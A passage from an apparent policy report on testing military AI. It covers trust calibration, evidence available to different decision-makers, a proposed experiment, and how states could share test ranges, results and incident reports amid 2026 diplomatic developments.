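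A bad reputation may also last. After Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI systems* reported a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible, although anonymous sources had already blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If those sources were right, people may have been quick to blame the Patriot because of its history.

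Some Ukrainian drone makers distrust automatic targeting. One developer, Matviyuk, told Livingstone that it captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. If that is accurate, refusing to depend on it is calibrated trust, not undertrust. However, the figure comes from a developer's remark rather than a published trial, and it doesn't cover false alarms. Software that misses more than half the targets could still help a pilot by spotting some that the pilot overlooks.

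Likewise, nobody knows whether the test pilots who switched off DARPA's dogfighting software rejected good manoeuvres or prevented an accident. Researchers can call a refusal undertrust only if they know how reliable the system was, and they are least likely to know that when the system has had little testing.

Unused systems also attract little attention. In a companion to their budget study, Konaev and colleagues predicted in 2020 that some American military AI projects would be "fielded yet rarely used". Distrust is only one possible reason, since a unit may also abandon software because it is slow or because the data has to be typed in twice. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to an inquiry, but leaving a program unused usually doesn't, so the known cases probably make overtrust look more common relative to undertrust than it is. Armed forces could learn more by recording how often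 units use each system and asking units that stop using one why they stopped.

### Whose trust, and what they can see

Soldiers are not the only people who have to decide whether to trust a military system. Others make different decisions and see different evidence.

| Group | What they decide | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Whether to act on an output | Training, written warnings and their own experience |
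| Commanders | Where and when to use the system | Test summaries and their staff's advice |
| Allies | Whether to fight alongside it | Whatever its owner shares |
| Legislators | Whether to pay for it and how to regulate it | Reports that the law requires, and briefings |
| The public | Whether to support its use | News reports, accidents and companies' claims |

For commanders, useful evidence shows how well a system does the task at hand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Australian doctrine, trust between commanders and subordinates depends on competence in an assigned task. If commanders applied the same standard to machines, a good average score over many tasks would not be enough to earn their trust.

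Allies may bear the risk of a system without seeing its test results. The Tornado's crew did not operate Patriot, but their lives depended on it. Distrust can also divide a coalition. CSET researchers warned in Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* that coordination could suffer if some allied commanders were less willing than others to use AI. Sharing test results might narrow that gap, but it wouldn't remove one caused by national law or attitudes.

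American legislators receive test reports on major weapons, but they have had trouble learning about the school strike in Minab. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then held on to it. In July legislators publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes certifying military AI systems before the government awards a contract, so that Congress and the armed forces would have the same evidence about where a system can be trusted.

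The public sees the fewest test results, especially since the Pentagon removed its test reports from its website. Asked about Minab in June, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the United States was responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The company may have good grounds for its pitch, but the public can't check them without access to the test results.

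These groups' trust can move in opposite directions, so a poll of one group is poor evidence about another. After Minab, voters and legislators might lose confidence in AI targeting while analysts who use it every day rely on it as much as before.

### How well the evidence supports the causal claim

The Patriot case supports the later steps of the chain well. Crews trusted the system without question, as they had learned to do, and a prominent failure then led the Air Force to restrict it severely. The first step, from too little testing to poor guidance, has much weaker support. The Army had the evidence about Patriot and ignored it, and outsiders don't yet know what evidence there was in the Minab case.

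Even if soldiers misjudged their systems more often in programmes that did less testing, the lack of testing might not be the cause. Rushed programmes may cut training as well as testing, and the lack of training could explain the soldiers' mistakes. An army that already trusts a system may also see little reason to test it, much as success in 1991 made the Army complacent about Patriot.

The experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues can't settle the matter, because they did not vary the advisers' reliability. Krause judged in 2021 that there was so little research on trust within the armed forces that policymakers had limited evidence to draw on.

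### A study that could test it

A better experiment would give similar platoons the same kind of software in two versions, one right 85 percent of the time and the other 97 percent. Testers would first run 300 trials of each version. At the invented price of $50,000 per trial, that would cost $30 million. The researchers would then assign the platoons at random to one of three groups:

- Platoons in the first group would learn the results of only 20 trials.
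- In the second, officers would receive a report on all 300 trials.
- In the third, instructors would also use the 300 results in training, so that soldiers practised with the software's typical mistakes.

All the platoons would train for the same number of hours. They would then use the software in an exercise with planted targets and simulated strikes, where a strike would be worthwhile only if alerts were right at least 95 percent of the time. Researchers would ask soldiers how often they thought the software was right and record which alerts they acted on. The main result would be how far the soldiers overestimated or underestimated the software's accuracy.

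Suppose platoons that knew of only 20 trials estimated, on average, that 91 percent of alerts were right. Using two versions would separate several possible effects of fuller evidence.

| Effect of fuller evidence | Trust in the 85% version | Trust in the 97% version |
|---|---|---|
| It improves calibration | Falls | Rises |
| It only reassures people | Rises | Rises |
| It only alarms them | Falls | Falls |
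| It makes no difference | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Soldiers in a platoon talk to one another, so the researchers would have to count platoons and not individuals. Suppose the average gap was 12 percentage points with thin evidence and 6 with full evidence, and that the gap varied between platoons with a standard deviation of 8. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need

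n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² / 6² ≈ 28 platoons

The three groups would need 84 platoons in all, half using each version. That is a large exercise, but comparing only the first two groups could miss the lesson of Patriot. If the training made a difference and the report alone did not, armies would learn that they must fund the use of test results as well as the tests.

The experiment would show how evidence affects trust, but not how a bigger budget does, because extra money may not produce more evidence if test ranges are fully booked. To study budgets, a defence ministry with enough money to expand testing in ten of 20 eligible programmes could choose the ten at random. An independent team would later measure how reliable all 20 systems were and how reliable their users believed them to be. With only 20 programmes, the study could detect only a large effect. The team would also have to warn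 users immediately if it found a dangerous fault, even if this spoiled the comparison.

The oversight list of the Pentagon's operational test office recently shrank. Researchers could compare users' trust in systems that left the list with their trust in similar systems that stayed on it, which would be cheaper but provide weaker evidence. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, and nobody appears to have measured trust across all the programmes before the change.

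## How states could help one another to test military AI

If the small army in the earlier example paid for a full test, it could afford only ten drones. If another army had already tested the same drone and shared the results, the small army could buy nearly 40 and still know a good deal about them. Savings like this support the last claim in the argument about underfunding, that states could reduce the problem together.

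Capacity-building is help that leaves a state able to do the work itself. Foreign testers might help the small army plan a winter trial, for example, so that its own officers could plan the next one. A confidence-building measure reduces mistrust between states. The army might tell its neighbours how it tests its drones before it flies them near the border, so that they worry less about accidents. Treaty verification means checking whether another state is keeping a legal promise, perhaps by inspecting a weapon that the treaty restricts. (Testers use "verification" differently, for checking a system against its specification.)

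An army can become very good at testing its own drones without learning anything about a rival's. Treaty inspectors have a harder job, because the rival could replace a weapon's software an hour after they left. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, doubts that military AI will allow inspections as intrusive as those in the nuclear field, and recommends keeping test records and logs from which investigators could reconstruct an incident. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, recommend testing protocols, confidence-building measures and a capacity-building programme, which states could adopt one at a time.

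### Trust in a machine and trust between states

An operator's trust in a machine is a belief about how often its output is right, and the operator can check that belief by comparing a few hundred alerts with what was there. Trust between governments concerns intentions, promises and how well each controls its own forces, and a government has no similar way to count how often a neighbour's intentions were peaceful.

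Test evidence can help both a weapon's crew and other states. Suppose a navy's automated gun fires on a neighbouring country's aircraft. If the navy had already explained how it tests the gun and when its crews switch it on, the neighbour would have some basis for judging whether the shot was an accident. The crew would use the same tests to learn when to keep the gun switched off. The crew needs detailed error rates, while the neighbour mainly needs to know the gun's limits and what the navy does when something goes wrong.

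Good test results can also alarm a rival. A report that a gun hits 99 percent of its targets would reassure its crew but probably worry a neighbouring state. States that disclose information to reassure others should therefore concentrate on limits and safeguards and reveal little about performance.

Argüello argues that states can cooperate before they trust each other, because the immediate aim is to make their behaviour more predictable to each other. This predictability resembles the thin trust that Roff and Danks described, in which a soldier knows what the other party will do without sharing its values.

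### What different states lack

A state's needs depend on how it gets its weapons. Many states would fit more than one row of this table because they build some systems and buy others.

| The state | What it lacks | Help that would make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Develops military AI | Agreed test methods, and realistic data from places and enemies it has not met | Joint research on methods, shared test scenes |
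| Buys it abroad | Testers, and contract rights to check the supplier's claims | Model contract clauses, visiting analysts, other buyers' results |
| Does neither yet | People who can judge whether a new weapon would be lawful | Training for lawyers and engineers together |

Argüello expects most states to buy, license or integrate advanced military AI, since a small group of states and companies controls the leading technology.

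States without weapons programmes may still have to review whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to decide whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so it covers bought and donated weapons as well as those built at home. Afina notes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that some states outside the protocol also carry out such reviews.

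A lawyer needs test results to complete this review. The law of war forbids weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. To apply that rule to an armed version of the drone, the lawyer would need to know how often it mistakes civilian lorries for military ones, in which conditions, and whether an operator has time to stop it. If the only trials took place in summer, the lawyer could approve the drone only for summer use or ask for more evidence. A major update to the drone could require another review.

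Neighbouring states could share a few engineers who help their lawyers to read test reports. Each government would remain responsible for its own decision.

### A small state buys a drone

Suppose a small army has $20 million, and its country is mountainous and under snow for five months each year. A foreign company offers a target-recognition drone for $500,000 each and advertises 96 percent accuracy. The army wants it for scouting, and will send a second drone to look more closely whenever the first raises an alert.

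Before signing a contract, the army should ask the company for:

- the counts behind the 96 percent, including vehicles found, vehicles missed and false alerts, separated by season, terrain and camouflage;
- the name of the organisation that ran the trials, and any trials it left out of the results;
- the sources of the training images, and proof that the developers had not seen the test images;
- the exact software version in the trials, and every change since then;
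- a list of known faults, with a promise to report new ones after the sale.

The contract matters as much as the data. Argüello proposes five questions for a buyer to settle before signing: who controls updates and remote access, which foreign laws bind the provider, whether the state can audit and test the system, who investigates an incident, and whether the state could leave the arrangement without losing an ability it needs. A provider that can update the drone remotely could replace the tested software overnight, so the army should insist on the right to delay an update until it has repeated a short test. It should also insist on the right to share its results with other buyers, which a supplier's secrecy clause might otherwise prevent.

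A company may refuse these terms for a $20 million order. Several small states buying together would have more bargaining power, and they could all use the same clauses.

The army doesn't have to repeat the supplier's whole test. If the supplier can show 299 successful missions in summer, the army can concentrate on what is different at home: snow, mountains and the way its likely enemy hides vehicles. For evidence that the drone finds at least 80 percent of vehicles under nets in snow, the army could fly it on ten winter days, hide five vehicles each day, and accept the drone if it misses no more than five of the 50.

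A drone that finds 80 percent of such vehicles would pass this test about 5 percent of the time, while one that finds 95 percent would pass 96 percent of the time. The drone from the winter exercise, which found 60 percent, would almost never pass. At the invented price of $50,000 a flight, the test would cost $500,000, the same as one drone. The army could then buy 39 drones and know whether they work in its winter conditions.

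A state helping another to test a drone could put out decoys as well as real vehicles during the test flights. If the drone found 46 of 50 vehicles and also reported 20 of 30 decoys as vehicles, about 70 percent of its alerts would be right. That would be accurate enough for sending a second drone, although the percentage would fall if the enemy used more decoys than the testers did.

The five vehicles on each test flight share the same light and weather, so they provide less information than five seen on different days. Ten flights are also too few to show much about how often the drone crashes or loses its signal, so the army must rely on the supplier's missions or another buyer's records for that.

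A partner could lend jamming equipment and realistic dummy vehicles, and send an analyst for a few weeks to help plan the flights. It could supply winter images that the company has never seen. If it already uses the drone, its own failure records might be its most valuable contribution. In return, the small army could share results from flights in its mountains, which may interest a partner that has none.

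A small army that gets another state's help with testing can end up depending on that state instead of on the supplier. The risk is greatest when the helper is the supplier's own government, which may want the sale to go ahead. The army can reduce this risk by having its own officers run the test flights and by keeping the recordings so that someone else can check the results.

### What buyers say they want

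In 2025, UNIDIR asked officials and specialists about such purchases at five regional consultations it ran for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands. According to Afina, participants in each region played officials who had two months to buy three systems: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of uncrewed scouts and software to support commanders' decisions. For each system, they voted for three of ten possible safeguards.

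For all three systems, many participants favored having access to the supplier's information from before deployment, including training data and test methods, and making the supplier responsible for consistent reliability. Participants put more weight on repeated performance reviews for the scouts and on repeated legal reviews for the decision software, which could influence who is attacked.

Independent third-party reviews received few votes overall. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East gave them almost none, while those from Europe and North America were more open to them. Many participants worried that an outside reviewer would leak secrets. Some suggested vetting the reviewer or giving the work to another government department or a parliamentary body.

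The votes are a rough guide to priorities. Afina warns that they don't represent the positions of whole regions, and a safeguard that came fourth on everyone's list would have received no votes. The deadline probably mattered too. An army would have to fly about five missions a day to complete 299 in two months, so a buyer with that deadline depends almost entirely on tests that others have already done.

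Many participants also wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, including retraining the software, but most of them said their states lacked the staff to do it. The right to retrain a model is of little use to an army if nobody there can tell whether the new version is better.

Participants in the consultations stressed that a state that buys military AI from private or foreign suppliers should run the tests itself or at least approve them. They also wanted an international guideline on what states should ask companies for, because some states can't assess AI systems by themselves.

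### Agreeing on methods

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have already agreed on the outline of such guidance. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that they drew up over nearly two years in a track 2 dialogue, in which academics and former officials talk without binding their governments.

The experts wanted systems tested from design to retirement. A fuller version of their text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, includes new tests before each move to a different operational environment, which would have revealed the drone's problem with snow. They also wanted testers to check whether operators can supervise a system under operational conditions, and to use red teams to find dangerous errors before deployment. They asked for special care with systems that keep learning in service, because they may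 drift into untested states.

It is encouraging that experts from rival powers could agree on the 22 practices. Their agreement suggests that governments could discuss test methods without first settling their larger disputes. But the experts kept to general terms and gave no numbers of trials, confidence levels or pass marks. A small army could not work out from them that it needed ten flights and 50 hidden vehicles.

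The next useful step would be for states to write worked examples of tests, each with a claim, a definition of failure, a number of trials and a rule for passing. These would be cheap to write and easy to share, because the arithmetic of a test contains no information about a particular weapon. Testers still lack reliable methods for AI agents, so states would have to pay for research before they could write examples for those systems. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states could add technical documents on testing to a future code of conduct.

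### Training people who can test

Documents on testing methods are of little use without people who can apply them. The experts in the track 2 dialogue recommended training programmes on testing that bring together technical, military, political and legal specialists. Argüello lists nine abilities that states need, including assessing systems, buying them carefully, supervising them and retiring them safely. Argüello argues that generic workshops are useful only if they strengthen such practical abilities.

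Someone who wants fewer AI weapons could reasonably oppose this help, because teaching officers to find faults also helps somebody repair them. If a tester discovers that netting defeats the drone, its developer learns what to fix, and the improved drone will find and kill more people.

States can still choose which help to give first, and to whom. Argüello would strengthen a state's ability to evaluate and supervise AI before helping that state get sensitive military capabilities. For example, a partner could teach a buyer to check a supplier's claims and to count the civilian vehicles that the software mislabels, but refuse it access to a range where it could tune its strikes. The partner should treat more advanced help much as it treats an arms sale, and withhold it from a government likely to use better weapons against civilians. Refusing all help is also risky, because many states will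 buy the weapons anyway and use them without knowing when they fail.

Earlier security assistance suggests that such help is more likely to last when the recipient firmly commits to using what donors provide and paying to run it. Donors have not always secured that commitment before paying for buildings and equipment. In the 1990s and early 2000s the United States spent about $95 million on a plant in Russia to dispose of rocket fuel. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches, so the plant had nothing to process. In 2007 GAO found that American money had improved security at Russian nuclear sites, but that it was uncertain whether Russia would maintain the improvements.

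A training programme could fail in the same way. If a partner trained ten testers and a quarter of those remaining left each year, only two or three would still be there after five years. The army would need to train replacements regularly and make testing a job that officers could stay in without harming their careers. Before paying for the first course, a donor could ask the army to commit posts, salaries and a first system to test.

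### Sharing ranges, simulators and test scenes

A test range is expensive to build but can serve many users. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, already gives companies access to a network of test centres in allied countries. For civilian AI, the European Commission and national governments have committed more than €220 million to shared test facilities for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. This funding shows that governments will pay for shared facilities, though weapons are harder to share than civilian software such as hospital scheduling programs.

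Allies have also tested together. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tried out AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles in England, where they retrained AI models during flights and shared the models with one another, according to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Sharing a full list of each model's failures may be harder politically than sharing the models themselves.

The incentive to let others pay discourages American programme managers from building test ranges, and it also affects governments. States that share the cost of a range could give themselves priority on it and charge everyone else the full daily cost. Free-riding is also limited because a state with deserts would still have to test in a desert.

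States that buy the same drone can save money by pooling their trials, without building a new test range. If three states each fly 100 missions without a failure, each can conclude from its own trials only that the drone fails on no more than about 3 percent of missions. Together they have 300 missions and can lower that limit to 1 percent. Each state pays $5 million, instead of the $15 million it would pay to fly all 300 missions alone. The missions must use the same software version, and the three armies must agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. If one army counts a lost signal as a failure and another does not, their combined total means very little.

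Sharing recorded test scenes would cost even less. If ten states each contributed 30 films of vehicles on their own terrain, with the correct answers marked, each state could test its software on all 300. A simulator could vary the light and weather in each scene, though testers would have to check the results against real flights.

Secrecy makes it hard for states to share test films. A film of a tank under a new camouflage net shows how well the net hides it, and a drone's score on the film shows an enemy how to hide from that drone. Developers who obtained the films could also tune their software to score well on them. A common body could hold the most sensitive films, run each member's software on them and report only the results. Members would have to trust that body with both their films and their software, so it would have to vet its staff and let members inspect its security. Close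 allies might accept this, but rivals almost certainly wouldn't.

Rival states could share methods, ordinary test scenes and descriptions of their testing procedures. Argüello suggests starting with practices that aren't sensitive, such as joint exercises on buying AI or responding to a hypothetical failure. Officials could learn from these exercises that nobody in their own ministry has the power to suspend a faulty system, although the exercises wouldn't measure any weapon's reliability.

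### Learning from one another's failures

Some faults are so rare that one user may never see them. If a drone attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 missions, an army that flies 300 missions a year has a 26 percent chance of seeing this in a year. If ten such armies use the drone, they fly 3,000 missions a year between them, and the chance that at least one of them sees the fault is 95 percent. If that army tells the others, they can restrict the drone before it happens to them.

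The 22 model practices include standards for investigating serious incidents with military AI. These could specify which incidents require an investigation, whether anyone outside the country takes part, how investigators get classified information and what they publish. Participants in UNIDIR's exercise wanted clear plans for suspending a system and tracing the cause of an incident. They also wanted rules on suppliers' liability, because buyers in poorer countries could otherwise have no legal way to pursue a foreign company.

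States will hesitate to report failures that an enemy could exploit. To reduce this risk, they can leave out the place, the unit and the mission, and report only the software version, the conditions and the mistake. They could send the report first to the supplier and other users of the system, then share it more widely once the fault is fixed. Even so, an army is unlikely to admit a fault during a war if the enemy could recreate the conditions that caused it.

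Failure reports alone can't show how often a system fails, because six reports might come from 600 missions or from 60,000. Ukraine's points scheme has the opposite problem, because it counts hits but not misses. Users would therefore have to report how many missions they flew as well as what went wrong.

Incident reports can also calm a crisis between states. Argüello recommends that states agree in advance on points of contact and on procedures for telling an accident from a deliberate attack. A neighbouring state might not believe an explanation of an incident, but it would at least receive one quickly from someone authorised to give it.

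### Accepting one another's results

A small army would save the most money by accepting a foreign test report without repeating the trials. Under mutual recognition, states agree in advance to accept one another's reports. Each state would need to know that a report covers the same version of the system, that the test conditions resemble its own, and that the testers were competent and independent.

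States could check the competence of AI test teams in much the same way that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks laboratories. The organisation sends laboratories samples whose contents they don't know, and a laboratory must keep doing well in these tests to remain on its list for analysing real samples. States could give several test teams the same drone software with planted faults. Teams that found the faults would earn recognition, and they would have to earn it again as the technology changed.

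This would be harder than identifying a chemical. A test can show whether a sample contains a nerve agent, but whether 90 percent precision is good enough depends on the mission and the consequences of an error. States should therefore recognise each other's measurements and let each buyer decide whether to field the weapon. For example, the small army might accept a partner's finding that the drone works in summer and still fly its own ten missions in snow.

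States that recognize one another's test results also need to guard against export interests, because a government that hopes to sell drones abroad has a reason to test them leniently. Buyers could ask for recordings of the tests and recheck a random sample, or accept results only from a test team that had no part in the sale.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have repeatedly endorsed testing and capacity-building in general terms. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls for military AI to undergo rigorous testing for well-defined uses throughout its life. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding.

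REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, produced the more detailed *Pathways to Action* in February 2026. States that endorse the document agree to promote robust TEVV, include it in their rules for buying weapons, and link each system to the uses they have tested it for. They also support legal reviews, incident reporting, regional centres of excellence and help for developing countries. These measures match much of what the small army would need.

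Support for the REAIM summits' texts has weakened, however. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed. By July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea, Pakistan and Ukraine. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted more than 50 endorsers for the first summit's text and more than 60 for the second's. The A Coruña text was the first that neither China nor the United States supported, and RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be another summit.

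Most states at the United Nations still favour discussing military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on the subject became broader and deeper during 2025. That December, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations. Argüello explains that the resolution treats testing and procurement as stages of a system's life covered by international law, and that it links capacity-building to narrowing the gap between richer and poorer countries.

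The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but opposed this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats feared it would lead towards "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. That objection to international control doesn't apply to two armies sharing the results of a drone test.

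Under the resolution, states met in Geneva for three days in June 2026. The United States stayed away and Russia opposed any binding measures, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Participants agreed on little more than further consultations. South Korea and the Netherlands sponsor the resolution, which the United Nations had adopted for a third year by early November, according to Korea.net's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The date suggests this was the committee vote, which comes before the full Assembly's.

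The separate talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles that include legal reviews of new weapons and risk assessments during testing. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons but did not publish it at the time. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had tried to weaken the text (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

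In November the convention's members gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible agreement, without promising that it would be binding, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

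A treaty could eventually require its members to test autonomous weapons, but states can help each other without waiting for one. Three buyers of the same drone, for example, can pool their trials under an ordinary agreement between defence ministries. The absence of the United States from recent declarations matters more in practice than the lack of a treaty, because the country has unusually large test ranges and long experience of independent testing. But it can still help its allies without endorsing anything at the United Nations, and other states also have useful knowledge to share. Ukraine, which has endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, has more recent combat experience with drones than almost any other country.

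Money is a more immediate problem than diplomacy. *Pathways to Action* contains no budget or deadline, and no promise from any state to pay for tests or train testers. Institutions in the Asia-Pacific region told UNIDIR that they struggled to fund even their work on governance and relied partly on philanthropy. If each of the 45 endorsers contributed $1 million a year, the total of $45 million would pay for 900 trials at the invented price of $50,000 each. That would cover three full tests of 300 missions, or 90 tests like the small army's ten winter flights.
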